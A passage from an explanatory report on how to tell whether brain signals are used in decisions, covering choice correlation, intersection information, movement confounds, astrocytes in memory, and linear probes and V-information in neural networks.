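A neuron that has no influence on a decision can still predict it if its activity varies together with that of neurons that do. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, analyse this with a close relative of choice probability called choice correlation. It is the correlation between a neuron's response and the animal's estimate of the stimulus, over repeated trials with the same stimulus. If the brain forms its estimate by multiplying each neuron's response by a weight and adding up the products, the choice correlation of neuron k is

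C(k) = (Σw)(k) / √( σ(k)² × wᵀΣw )

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together (their covariance), and σ(k)² is the variance of neuron k. The variance of the animal's estimate is wᵀΣw. The quantity (Σw)(k) is the sum of every neuron's weight times its covariance with neuron k, so neuron k's own weight appears in only one term.

Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the brain reads only neuron 1. The weights w are (1, 0), so Σw is (1, 0.5) and wᵀΣw is 1. The choice correlations are therefore 1 for neuron 1 and 0.5 for neuron 2, although neuron 2 has no effect on the choice.

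Conversely, a neuron can contribute to a choice without being correlated with it. Suppose that only neuron 1 responds to the stimulus, but neuron 2 shares some of its noise. The best estimate subtracts half of neuron 2's response from neuron 1's, which cancels part of the shared noise. With weights of (1, −0.5), Σw is (0.75, 0), so neuron 2 has a choice correlation of zero. Yet without neuron 2, the standard deviation of the estimate would rise from 0.87 to 1, raising the animal's discrimination threshold by about 15 percent. A researcher who examined neuron 2 alone would find no information about either the stimulus or the choice and would probably call its activity noise.

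If the brain weights its neurons optimally, the formula reduces to C(k) = ϑ / ϑ(k), where ϑ is the animal's discrimination threshold and ϑ(k) is the threshold of an observer who could use only neuron k. Choice correlation then reflects the neuron's sensitivity, regardless of its weight. If the weighting is not optimal, researchers need to know Σ to infer the weights, and measuring Σ would require recording from a very large number of neurons at once.

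Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues propose combining choice correlations with the effects of silencing to estimate the weight of a whole area without measuring Σ in detail. They apply the method to monkeys judging which way they are moving. Neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) predict these judgements better than neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), but silencing MSTd impairs performance and silencing VIP does not. Depending on how the noise is shared, these results could mean that the brain gives VIP too little weight or too much.

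Silencing an area can leave performance unchanged even though the area influences choices, if the brain gives it too much weight. Suppose MSTd and VIP provide independent estimates with variances of 1 and 3, and the brain averages them. The average has a variance of (1 + 3) / 4 = 1. Its correlation is 0.87 with VIP's estimate but only 0.5 with MSTd's, so VIP predicts choices better. If VIP is silenced and the brain relies on MSTd alone, the variance is still 1 and performance stays the same. If MSTd is silenced instead, the variance triples.

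The same could be true of LIP, so the result from Katz and colleagues does not prove that the brain ignores LIP. To distinguish the two explanations for VIP, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest measuring choice correlations while one of the areas is silent.

### Choice signals that arrive from elsewhere

Hou and colleagues tried to separate a neuron's influence on a decision from signals that reach it from other areas. They recorded from MT in two monkeys and from V4, another visual area, in two others. They recorded both spikes and the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells. This voltage persists when muscimol stops the local neurons from spiking. They calculated choice probability from its strength in different frequency bands.

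Silencing impaired the monkeys' judgements, so the researchers compared trials of matched difficulty. Between 70 and 150 hertz, choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501, no better than chance. Between 30 and 70 hertz it hardly changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. The local neurons were silent, so their spikes could not have carried the lower-band signal to the rest of the brain. The signal must have come from activity elsewhere that also predicted the choice.

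Hou and colleagues consider the loss of the higher-frequency signal consistent with a causal role, but the evidence for this is weaker because activity in this band closely follows local spiking. Muscimol would therefore have abolished the signal whether or not any other area used those spikes.

### Intersection information

A decoder can be as misleading as choice probability. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the "decoder's dictum", the idea that being able to decode information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. In their example, from human brain scans, decoders find the direction of motion more easily in primary visual cortex than in the human counterpart of MT, even though most cells in the MT counterpart encode direction and fewer than half of those in primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. The decoder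 may be relying on a bias in how the signal is spread across the scan.

de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, trace the difficulty to the question of who receives the information. In a simple thermostat, the current in a wire tells the heater to turn on or off. If the heater responded only to the timing of pulses, an engineer could still learn something from the strength of the current, but the heater could not. Similarly, a decoder shows what an experimenter can learn from a brain area, which may differ from what the next area can use.

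Stefano Panzeri, Giuseppe Pica and colleagues developed a measure called intersection information to better estimate which information the animal uses. A neuron may carry unrelated information about the stimulus and the choice. For example, its early spikes might depend on the stimulus and its late spikes on a habit of choosing the left side. Intersection information includes only the information that is about both the stimulus and the choice.

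*Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex*, a study of learning, describes the calculation. For a stimulus S, response R and choice C, intersection information is the smaller of two quantities:

SI(C; {S; R}) = max [ I(S; R) − I(S; R | C) ]

SI(S; {C; R}) = max [ I(C; R) − I(C; R | S) ]

I(S; R) is the mutual information between stimulus and response, and I(S; R | C) is what remains of it once the choice is known, so the difference in the first line is the part of the link between stimulus and response that the choice accounts for. The maximum is over all joint probability distributions that keep the relationships between stimulus and choice and between response and choice as they were in the data. This excludes information that only appears when the stimulus and response are considered together. The second line swaps stimulus and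 choice. Taking the smaller value ensures, among other things, that a response unrelated to the stimulus scores zero.

Intersection information is zero for every neuron if the animal guesses at random, however well the neurons encode the stimulus. If the animal never makes a mistake, stimulus and choice are the same variable, and intersection information equals the mutual information between stimulus and neural response. The measure therefore adds to mutual information only when the animal makes errors, which well-trained animals rarely do.

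The calculation also requires the probability of every combination of stimulus, response and choice. With two stimuli, two choices and ten neurons that are each either active or silent, there are 2 × 2 × 1,024, or 4,096, combinations, but an animal may complete only a few hundred trials in a session. Researchers therefore have to group or summarise the responses first, and correct the estimates of information, which small samples tend to inflate.

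Intersection information can rule out information that has no relation to the choice, but it can't establish that the brain uses the rest. In the four-unit network, the input, the unread copy C and the output always agree, so C has 1 bit of intersection information, the same as unit A. *MINT*, a 2025 paper on software for such calculations, describes intersection information as sensory information that "is read out to inform behavior", which is too strong.

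Researchers can even decode information equally well from animals that use it more and animals that use it less. *Anterior cingulate neurons combine outcome monitoring of past decisions* compares how well researchers could decode the history of recent trials with how much that history affected an animal's choices, and finds no overall relationship.

### Movements that look like noise or thought

Animals move while they decide, and activity related to these movements can resemble a choice signal. In *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex*, Lee, Weissenberger and colleagues (2024) trained mice to lick when they heard a click. Of 2,649 midbrain neurons, 1,272 responded differently on hits, when the mouse licked after the click, than on misses, when it didn't. Only 97 responded significantly to the click itself. Decoders could distinguish hits from misses even in mice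 that had lost their auditory cortex, so the difference does not require it. But mice move their tongues and receive water only on hits. Lee and colleagues think the sound of licking was too faint to matter much, though the movement or the water could still explain the difference.

Researchers usually account for the movement an animal makes to report its choice. In *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019) also measured movements that the task did not require. Their mice held a pair of handles to start a trial, saw lights or heard clicks on one side, waited for a second, and licked a spout on the same side. Meanwhile, cameras and sensors recorded whisking, changes in the pupil, movements of the nose and hind legs, and many other movements that the paper calls uninstructed. Licking and grabbing the handles were instructed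 movements.

To relate all this to brain activity, they built an encoding model, which works in the opposite direction from a decoder and predicts activity from events. For an event such as a flash or a lick, the model learns a time course of activity around it. For a continuous measurement such as pupil size, it learns a single weight. The prediction at each moment is the sum of all these contributions. Explained variance is

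R² = 1 − (variance of the prediction errors) / (variance of the activity)

calculated on data that the model has not seen. The researchers measured R² for each group of variables alone, and then the loss in R² when they scrambled that group in the full model. The loss is the group's unique contribution.

| Variables | Across the cortex, alone | Across the cortex, unique | Single neurons, alone | Single neurons, unique |
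|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task events, including stimulus and choice | 17.6% | 2.9% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% | 32.6% | 21.2% |

The values across the cortex come from imaging 11 mice through the skull, where the full model explained 41 percent of the variance. Those for single neurons come from more than 13,000 cells in ten mice, where it explained 37 percent. A model with only task events predicted the average trial almost perfectly but missed most of the variation between trials, which researchers often treat as noise. Uninstructed movements predicted much of that variation. More than half of the total variance remained unexplained, so "dominated" in the paper's title is true only in comparison with the other variables in the model.

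Movements also contributed to average activity that could look like a decision gradually forming. In a frontal area that helps control licking, this activity rose smoothly from the stimulus to the response. Musall and colleagues separated the task-related part of the rise from the parts due to movement. The task-related part grew during the stimulus and then levelled off, uninstructed movements accounted for much of the rise during the delay, and instructed movements became the main contributor about 350 milliseconds before the response.

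Activity that a movement predicts may or may not be noise. A neuron might fire whenever a mouse shifts a hind leg. If that firing neither informs the decision nor keeps the circuit working, it is noise as far as the decision is concerned, however well the movement predicts it. But visual cortex may need signals about movement to interpret a shifting image. The effect of movement also seems to be smaller in monkeys than in mice. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports that movements did predict activity in monkey visual cortex when the researchers did not control what fell on the retina. Eye movements change the image on the retina, so some activity that seems related to movement may be an ordinary response to what the animal sees.

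### What remains of choice signals across the brain

Larger recordings have since shown how widespread these signals are. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The work was part of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members train mice on the same task. The mice turned a wheel left or right to bring a striped patch to the centre of a screen. In 172 of 201 brain regions, decoders could predict the choice from activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved.

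That number includes regions that may have responded only to the stimulus, or to patches appearing more often on one side, because both are correlated with the choice. When the researchers compared trials that differed only in the choice, about 4 percent of neurons still fired differently for left and right choices. They tested noisy neurons one at a time, so they may have missed weak signals spread over many cells. The comparison also can't separate a decision to turn left from preparation for the turn, because the mice reported every choice by turning.

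Angelaki and colleagues found another problem when decoding wheel speed. As a control, they tried to predict wheel movements in one session from neural activity in a different session, often from a different mouse. The predictions were fairly accurate for speed, presumably because all the mice tended to move at similar points in a trial. A decoder can therefore do better than chance on a variable with no connection to the recorded neurons, so its success is only weak evidence of a connection unless it beats this control.

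Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, used a task that kept the decision and the response further apart. Mice heard a high or low tone, waited 1.2 seconds, and licked left or right. The recordings covered more than 50,000 neurons. The researchers first tried to predict the choice from video of the face and paws alone. They scored the predictions on the same scale as choice probability, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.51 before the tone, averaged 0.66 from partway through the tone to the end of the delay, and reached 0.99 once the mice were licking. Unlike choice probability, this score does not hold the stimulus fixed, so the movements may have been reactions to the tone. Still, a neuron that only tracked jaw movement would have appeared to signal the coming choice.

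The movements differed between mice and between days. One mouse kept still before licking left on one day, but swung a paw before licking left on the next. Wang and colleagues used trials on which the video was misleading, such as those where a mouse moved as it usually did before licking left but then correctly licked right. They classed neurons as choice-modulated if their firing followed the choice on these trials, and as movement-modulated if it followed the movements in the video. Some neurons fell into both groups.

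Choice signals were still present in several regions under this test. Choice-modulated neurons outnumbered movement-modulated ones by 4.8 to 1 in the frontal licking area and 4.3 to 1 in the midbrain, but by only 1.2 to 1 in the medulla, which controls movements of the face and mouth. Subtracting the activity predicted from movements before looking for choice signals gave largely consistent results.

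### Correcting too much or too little

Subtracting movement-related activity can remove a real choice signal if the decision causes the movement. Let c be the choice, equal to +1 or −1, and suppose a neuron's response r is simply c. The jaw follows the decision imperfectly, so its movement is m = c + η, where η is independent variation with variance v. The best linear prediction of r from m is m / (1 + v), and subtracting it leaves v / (1 + v) of the original choice signal. If v is 0.25, one fifth remains, so the correction has removed 80 percent of a signal that the jaw movement did not cause. The more closely the jaw follows the decision, the more of the signal disappears.

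A correction removes too little when the camera misses part of the movement. Suppose the neuron responds only to the jaw, and errors in tracking the jaw have the same variance as its movement. Subtracting the best prediction of the neuron's activity from the tracked movement then removes only half of the neuron's link with the choice. The other half looks like a choice signal that movement cannot explain. Movements outside the picture have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues mention posture and the hind legs as examples, and leave open whether they captured every relevant movement.

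A better camera can capture missed movements, but it doesn't stop a correction for movement from removing real choice signals. In the data from Musall and colleagues, uninstructed movements could account for about 83 percent of what the task variables explained across the cortex. No regression can determine whether that shared part belongs to the movements or the task variables. Musall and colleagues therefore treat what a variable explains alone as the upper limit on its contribution, and what only that variable explains as the lower limit. For the task variables, these limits are 17.6 and 2.9 percent. Reporting both would be more honest than presenting what remains after a correction as the true choice signal.

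Timing narrows the possibilities a little. Wang and colleagues shifted the video forwards and backwards to find which moment best matched each neuron's activity. On average, the activity of somatosensory neurons best matched movements about 13 milliseconds earlier, and the activity of neurons in the frontal licking area best matched movements about 9 milliseconds later. Activity that follows a movement did not cause it, but activity that precedes one could be a command to move, the decision behind the command, or an unread copy of either.

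To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues suggest disturbing an area's activity only along the pattern that carries one kind of information. If an experimenter altered the choice pattern but not the movement pattern, and the mouse then licked the other way, that would be much better evidence that the brain uses the choice signal than any correction can provide.

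## Astrocytes: support cells or part of memory

Neuroscientists rarely doubt that neurons compute, though they often disagree about whether the brain uses a particular neuron's signal. For most of the last century, they were nearly as sure that glia don't compute. Findings about astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glial cell, have cast the most doubt on that view.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge*, researchers knew by the 1950s that astrocytes remove leftover neurotransmitters (the chemicals neurons use to signal to one another), soak up potassium and secrete substances that neurons need for energy. Neurons release potassium when they fire, and too much of it around them can make them fire uncontrollably. These jobs are plainly support, since neurons fail without them but a steady supply of energy carries no information about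 whether the animal is looking at a face or a tree. Astrocytes, like other glia, don't fire spikes, so electrodes that pick up spikes reveal little about them.

In 1989, a student in Stephen Smith's laboratory at Yale added the neurotransmitter glutamate to a dish of brain cells and saw waves of calcium spread from one astrocyte to the next. Calcium has since become the usual measure of astrocyte activity. One human astrocyte can reach up to two million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Its calcium waves last from seconds to minutes, whereas neurons signal within milliseconds. An astrocyte therefore seems badly suited to passing on a single message, but it could adjust a whole circuit at once.

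### Setting the state of a circuit

Three papers in the journal *Science* in 2025 examined how astrocytes respond to noradrenaline, a neuromodulator that the brain releases when an animal is aroused or startled. One of them, *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), studied nerve cords taken from fruit fly larvae. The astrocytes did not respond to dopamine, glutamate or two other signalling chemicals added one at a time, but they did after exposure to the fly's equivalent of noradrenaline (The Transmitter, *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior*).

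Noradrenaline weakens synapses in slices of mouse brain. Lefton and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses*, found that this effect disappeared when they deleted noradrenaline receptors from astrocytes, and also when they silenced astrocytes by any of three methods. The effect did not depend on the neurons' own noradrenaline receptors, though neuroscientists had thought that noradrenaline acted on neurons directly.

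In zebrafish larvae, the cells that correspond to astrocytes seem to count failed attempts to swim forward. When a larva swims against a simulated current without getting anywhere, calcium builds up in these cells as the failed attempts add up, and the larva gives up after about 20 seconds. In earlier experiments, Misha Ahrens and his team disabled the cells with a laser, and the fish never stopped swimming. When the researchers activated the cells artificially, the fish stopped right away. According to the 2025 paper, the cells release the energy molecule ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cell and excites neurons that suppress swimming.

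The zebrafish result comes close to this report's definition of computation, because the calcium level reflects how often the fish has failed and downstream neurons respond to it. However, the experiments only switched the astrocytes fully on or off, so they can't distinguish a graded signal from an on-off switch. The evidence would be stronger if raising the calcium halfway made the fish give up after about half the usual number of attempts.

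### Astrocyte calcium and fear

Bukalo, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocytes enable amygdala neural representations supporting memory*, studied the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear memory. They played male mice a 30-second burst of white noise three times, each ending with a shock to the feet. Over the next two days, the mice heard the noise 50 times in a different chamber without any shocks. At first they froze, which showed that they remembered, but they gradually froze less, a change called extinction. Back in the original chamber, the noise made them freeze again.

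Calcium in the astrocytes followed the same course. In 17 mice, the shocks raised it during training but the noise did not. By the next day the noise raised it too, and this response shrank with extinction and returned in the original chamber. Mice that had heard the noise without shocks, or received shocks without the noise, showed little response. In five mice, the researchers recorded astrocytes on one side of the brain and neurons on the other, and the astrocytes took longer to peak. They could therefore be following a fear state that neurons had already produced.

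The researchers also trained a decoder on 110 separate calcium events from six mice, and it distinguished the seconds during the noise from the seconds before it. The experiment used only one sound, so this result shows only that calcium changes when the noise plays. The decoder would also have worked if the cells reacted to any alarming event.

Bukalo and colleagues altered astrocyte calcium in three ways to test whether it matters. For two of them, they put an artificial receptor into astrocytes and activated it with a drug half an hour before extinction training. Activating the receptor hM3Dq made calcium surge and then stay low for at least two hours, and even a shock produced almost no response. Activating the receptor hM4Di increased calcium activity. The third method, CalEx, used a molecular pump that continuously removes calcium from the cell.

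| Method | Astrocyte calcium | Freezing at first recall | Freezing the day after extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| hM3Dq (11 mice, 9 controls) | brief surge, then low | less than controls | more than controls |
| hM4Di (12 mice, 9 controls) | raised | more than controls | more than controls |
| CalEx | lowered permanently | less than controls | less than controls |

At first recall, lower astrocyte calcium went with less freezing and higher calcium with more. The CalEx result also makes it unlikely that the initial calcium surge explains the effect of hM3Dq. Extinction, however, was impaired whether the drug had lowered calcium or raised it, much as a processor can fail if its supply voltage is too low or too high. Astrocyte calcium thus looks more like a control on the strength of recall, and more like a condition that has to stay within limits for extinction.

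The memory could form without normal astrocyte calcium. When Bukalo and colleagues activated hM3Dq before or just after training, the mice later froze as much as usual. This result makes it hard to argue that the calcium response to the shock stores the memory in astrocytes in this region.

### Weaker coding without weaker activity

Bukalo and colleagues then measured neuronal activity while hM3Dq kept astrocyte calcium low. The total neuronal response to the noise did not change, nor did the spontaneous activity of neurons in brain slices. The astrocytes were evidently still nourishing the neurons and clearing away their waste, since a failure of either would probably have changed these measurements.

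Recordings of individual neurons did reveal a difference. All 15 mice had the receptor; seven received the drug and eight received an inactive injection. In the drug group, fewer neurons increased their activity when the noise began. A decoder detected the noise better with more neurons, up to 100, but it never did as well with neurons from the drug group. From the rate of improvement, the researchers estimated that each neuron in the drug group carried about a third less information about the noise. Total activity can hide such a loss, because a weaker response in one neuron can cancel out a stronger response in another.

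In mice with the calcium pump, the neurons that connect the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex also responded less often to the noise. This comparison is less reliable because it includes at most 12 neurons from control mice and 18 from treated mice.

Switching B off in the four-unit network likewise stops information about x from reaching the output, though B carries none of it. So the loss of information in the neurons doesn't show that the astrocytes held it. A better test would keep astrocyte calcium at its usual average while preventing it from changing with the noise. If the mice still froze normally, the amygdala would need the calcium but not the information in it.

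### Astrocytes that become active with a memory

Memory researchers call the physical trace of a memory an engram, a term Josselyn and Tonegawa credit to Richard Semon in *Memory engrams* (2020). Researchers usually look for engrams by tagging cells that switch on the gene Fos, a sign of recent activity. They can then reactivate or silence the tagged cells, as in the dentate gyrus experiments that made mice freeze in a harmless place.

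Benjamin Deneen's team at Baylor College of Medicine tagged astrocytes in the mouse hippocampus that were active during fear learning. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall* reports that when the researchers reactivated these astrocytes, mice froze in a room where they had never received a shock. Activating other astrocytes did not make them freeze. When the team deleted the gene NFIA from the tagged astrocytes, the mice no longer recalled the fear, but they could still recall other memories, according to Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes’ Role in Memory Storage and Recall Uncovered*. This effect is more specific than we would expect from a loss of general support.

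However, mice without NFIA in these astrocytes froze again when the researchers activated the engram neurons directly. The neurons evidently still had the connections needed to produce the fear response, but the mice had lost a way of activating them. Sheena Josselyn, who was not involved in the study, compared the astrocytes to a pointing device that shows where to look for the engram.

Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, tagged astrocytes across most of the mouse brain and found instead that few switched on Fos during fear learning, but many did when the mice recalled the fear a day later, especially in the amygdala. These mice had spent three days getting used to the chamber before training. In mice that had not, astrocytes switched on Fos widely during training too. Bakr and Salama (2026), in *Beyond neurons*,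 think this difference reconciles the two studies, because the mice in the Deneen team's study had not seen the chamber before. If so, some of the astrocytes that team tagged may have been responding to a new place and not to the shock.

Dewa and colleagues worked out why recall has this effect. Over the day after training, amygdala astrocytes produce more noradrenaline receptors, which makes them more sensitive to the noradrenaline that arrives during recall. They also need activity from nearby neurons to respond. Stimulating either amygdala neurons or the cells that release noradrenaline alone tagged few astrocytes, but stimulating both tagged many. An astrocyte that responds only when two signals coincide is doing what would count as computation in an artificial network, provided that later cells use the result.

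The effect on behaviour appeared only at later recalls. In 11 mice, the researchers used a protein to weaken signalling in the astrocytes tagged at the first recall. These mice froze less at the second recall, whereas 13 control mice did not. In another experiment, the researchers added extra noradrenaline receptors to astrocytes before a single-shock training session. The mice froze normally at the first recall and more than controls at the second. After stronger training, the extra receptors made mice freeze more in a different chamber, so their memory was less precise.

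Dewa and colleagues conclude that these astrocytes probably don't hold the content of the memory, because disturbing them left the first recall unchanged. The evidence for this comes mainly from the experiment with extra receptors. The silencing experiment could not have affected the first recall, because the researchers used that recall to choose which astrocytes to silence. They suggest that the astrocytes create a "permissive microenvironment" in which neurons can stabilise the memory.

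Another mechanism seems to make memories last. Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes Actively Dictate Long-Term Memory Persistence* describes work on ankyrin-2, a protein that helps astrocytes hold on to engram neurons. When researchers disrupted this mechanism, memories formed normally but faded within weeks.

### Could astrocytes store a memory?

In *Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2025), Leo Kozachkov, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Dmitry Krotov used a mathematical model to show that astrocytes can in principle store memories. An associative memory recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. Most models of this kind store patterns in the strengths of the connections between neurons. In this one, each astrocyte's many fine branches wrap around synapses, and calcium moving between the branches links the synapses. The strengths of those links can hold the memories. Because the links connect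 pairs of synapses and not just pairs of neurons, the number of memories per unit rises as the network grows, whereas it stays constant in earlier biologically plausible versions.

The model shows that astrocytes could store memories even though they lack spikes, but it is not evidence that they do. Its designers chose how calcium moves between the branches, and nobody has shown that learning adjusts this movement in a real astrocyte in the way the model requires.

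### The astroengram dispute

In 2026, Marta Navarrete of the Cajal Neuroscience Center and her colleagues proposed that memory traces include an "astroengram". The idea builds on her team's work in the nucleus accumbens, a small forebrain structure that processes reward, as described in *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026). Mice learned to link a flash of light with sugar water from dispensers on both sides of a chamber, and came to prefer one side. Reactivating astrocytes that had been active during learning strengthened the preference, while silencing them led the mice to visit the two sides more evenly.

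Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are "necessary and also sufficient for memory", although she says that nobody has tested whether they can store one. The review *Glial-Dopamine crosstalk* goes further and describes astrocytes as actively encoding motivation, rather than broadly controlling gain, which is how strongly a circuit responds to its input. But the dispenser results don't exclude gain control. Suppose neurons hold a preference for the left side, and astrocytes multiply its effect on behaviour. More astrocyte activity would then strengthen the preference and less would weaken it, even though the astrocytes had no information about left or right.

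The freezing of Deneen's mice in a harmless room is harder to explain if astrocytes simply multiply neurons' activity, because there should have been little fear to multiply. But neurons are rarely completely silent, and activating the tagged astrocytes made the engram neurons more active. Amplifying their background activity enough might have caused the freezing.

Jun Nagai, who led the work by Dewa and colleagues, thinks it is too early to include astrocytes in the engram. In 2009, Josselyn's group erased a fear memory by destroying the neurons involved in learning it, while destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. No experiment has shown anything comparable for astrocytes. Nagai suspects that astrocytes help control how neurons gain access to a memory, which would also explain why fear returned in the mice without NFIA.

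Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal raises a different concern, that studies of fear may confuse memory with emotional state. A calmer mouse will freeze less even if it remembers the shock perfectly. When his team reduced the number of receptors for adrenaline-like stress signals on amygdala astrocytes, mice became bold enough to peer over the edge of a raised platform. Bukalo and colleagues found that activating hM3Dq did not change how anxiously mice behaved in several standard tests, including one with a raised maze. This makes general calm a less likely explanation for their result, but it doesn't address studies that used other methods. Murphy-Royal also notes that the astrocyte calcium response in Nagai's study lasts no more than about two weeks, which may be too short for a memory that lasts a lifetime.

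### The experiment that would separate the views

The obvious test is to tag astrocytes during learning, then reactivate them while silencing the surrounding neurons. If astrocytes only help neurons access the memory, the animal should fail to recall it.

Nagai says the tools for this do not yet exist. Researchers need to switch astrocyte signalling on and off at a chosen moment, but the protein his team uses to weaken it stays in the cells permanently. Methods designed for neurons can also behave unpredictably in astrocytes. For example, hM4Di silences neurons but increased astrocyte calcium in Bukalo and colleagues' experiments. Calcium can also pass between astrocytes through the channels that connect them, so activating a few tagged cells may activate their neighbours. *Astrocyte regulation of behavioral outputs* adds that controlling large numbers of astrocytes with light may push them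 outside their normal range. Dheeraj Roy of the University at Buffalo is more optimistic. He says engineered viruses can now target astrocytes with 90 to 95 percent specificity, and that in principle researchers could already tag both kinds of cell in one mouse and control them separately.

Even with perfect tools, a failure to recall would prove little. As Murphy-Royal points out, silencing the neurons that make a mouse freeze should prevent freezing whatever the astrocytes are doing. The mouse could not express the memory even if it were stored entirely in astrocytes. Freezing would be more informative, but only if the mouse froze in response to the learned cue and not from general fear.

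Comparing two memories might avoid some of these problems. Researchers could tag one group of astrocytes while a mouse learned to go left for water and another while it learned to go right, then reactivate each group in the same neutral setting. If the mouse went left when the first group was reactivated and right when the second was, the astrocytes' activity would at least carry information about which memory to use. That would distinguish a specific signal from a general increase in fear, motivation or gain. It would not show that astrocytes store the memories, because they might only select a memory that neurons store.

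### When support becomes context

Part of the disagreement is about what the task is, and a small change to the four-unit network makes this easier to see. Its output is still y = A × B, and A still copies x, but B is now 1 in one context and 0 in another. For example, x could represent whether anything is moving near a house, and B whether the owner has armed the alarm.

If the task is to sound an alarm when something moves while the alarm is armed, B computes, because it supplies one of the two values that determine the correct output. If x and the context are each set by a fair coin toss, B carries about 0.31 bits of information about the output, as it did when an experimenter switched it off half the time. A now carries the same amount, and nothing in the network marks one as the signal and the other as the context.

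If the task is only to report movement, B plays a supporting role. Its value carries no information about x, and an output of 0 when something is moving is now a failure rather than a correct lack of response. B has to be 1 for the network to work, just as a computer needs its power supply on. The unit and its connections are the same in both cases.

Gain works the same way, except that B can also take values in between. B is support if it is always high enough for A's signal to get through, and it is part of the computation if it varies with circumstances and the correct response varies with it.

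In Bukalo and colleagues' experiment with trained mice, the sound corresponds to x, and whether it still predicts danger corresponds to context. Astrocytes that make neurons more responsive are support if the task is to detect the sound. If the task is to freeze only when the sound is dangerous, astrocytes that give neurons information about how dangerous it is are computing. Controlling access to a memory or setting an emotional state, the roles that Nagai and Murphy-Royal suggest, could therefore count as computation even if astrocytes store nothing, but only if they supply the information about danger. If neurons already have that information and astrocyte activity only follows theirs, astrocyte calcium may be closer to unit C, the unused copy of x.

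### Chirimuuta's objection

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objects to dividing the brain into computation and support. *Single Idea 24494*, an entry in an online catalogue of philosophical ideas, reports her argument in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that treating the brain as a computer separates information processing from "mere background support" and neglects countless layers of biological complexity. On this view, the division is an idealisation, a simplification that makes the brain easier to study but may not match anything in the brain itself. The entry's compiler finds the objection especially persuasive against the claim that an entirely different background could support the same functions.

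Neuroscientists' models of neuromodulation contained only neurons, Douglas Fields, formerly of the US National Institutes of Health, told Quanta Magazine. The models left out astrocytes, which turned out to matter, and so gave researchers no reason to look for them.

The division between support and computation is best treated as a hypothesis about a particular task, not as a way of classifying cells. To call astrocytes support in a fear task is then to predict that mice would behave normally if their astrocyte calcium stayed at its average level. That prediction could fail while a similar one about energy supply held, even in the same astrocyte. A part can also count as support for a task in one brain even if nothing else could do the same job.

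This doesn't fully answer Chirimuuta, because many biological processes vary a little with the task. Potassium builds up around neurons that have been firing, so its level carries some information about their recent activity and affects how readily their neighbours fire. Holding potassium at its average level might change behaviour slightly, and no experiment can determine how small that change must be for potassium to count as support.

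## Probes on neural networks: information a model holds and information it uses

Interpretability researchers can hold any unit in an artificial network at its average activation, which neuroscientists can't yet do with an astrocyte's calcium while an animal behaves. They still often start as neuroscientists do, by checking what information they can decode from recorded activity, most often with a linear probe.

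A linear probe turns the list of activations h that a model produces for a word into a probability for each possible label:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A holds a set of weights for each label, and b holds a constant for each. To train the probe, researchers run the model on text that people have labelled, then adjust A and b, but not the model, until the correct labels get high probabilities. The probe's accuracy is how often its most probable label is correct on new text, so it measures how well weighted sums of the activations predict the label.

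In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to recover parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. The probe chose among 45 tags and was right for 97.2 percent of words. ELMo may represent parts of speech, or its activations may only identify each word, and the probe may have memorised which tag usually goes with it.

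### Information that a limited reader can extract

Mutual information is little help here. Each layer of a network is a fixed function of the layer before, and a fixed function can't add information about the input or about any label that depends on it. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two successive layers and Y is the label, then

I(Y; h₂) ≤ I(Y; h₁)

By this measure, no layer scores higher than the first, and the raw text scores at least as high as any layer.

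Suppose a network receives two random bits and has to report whether they differ. Its first layer copies both bits, and its second layer holds a single number, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. Both layers carry 1 bit of information about the answer, although only the second has computed it. A linear probe distinguishes the layers because it can classify all four cases correctly from the second but at most three from the first. No straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

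A measure called V-information makes this precise by counting only what a limited family of readers, V, can extract:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average value of −log₂ q(y | h) that any reader in the family can achieve, where q(y | h) is the probability the reader gives to the correct label after receiving h. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers that receive nothing. If V contains only linear probes, the second layer in the example has 1 bit of V-information about the answer and the first has none. The best a linear probe on the first layer can do is give each answer a probability of one half, because a probe that favors the correct answer in three cases loses more on the fourth than it gains on those three. Unlike mutual information, V-information can grow from layer to layer.

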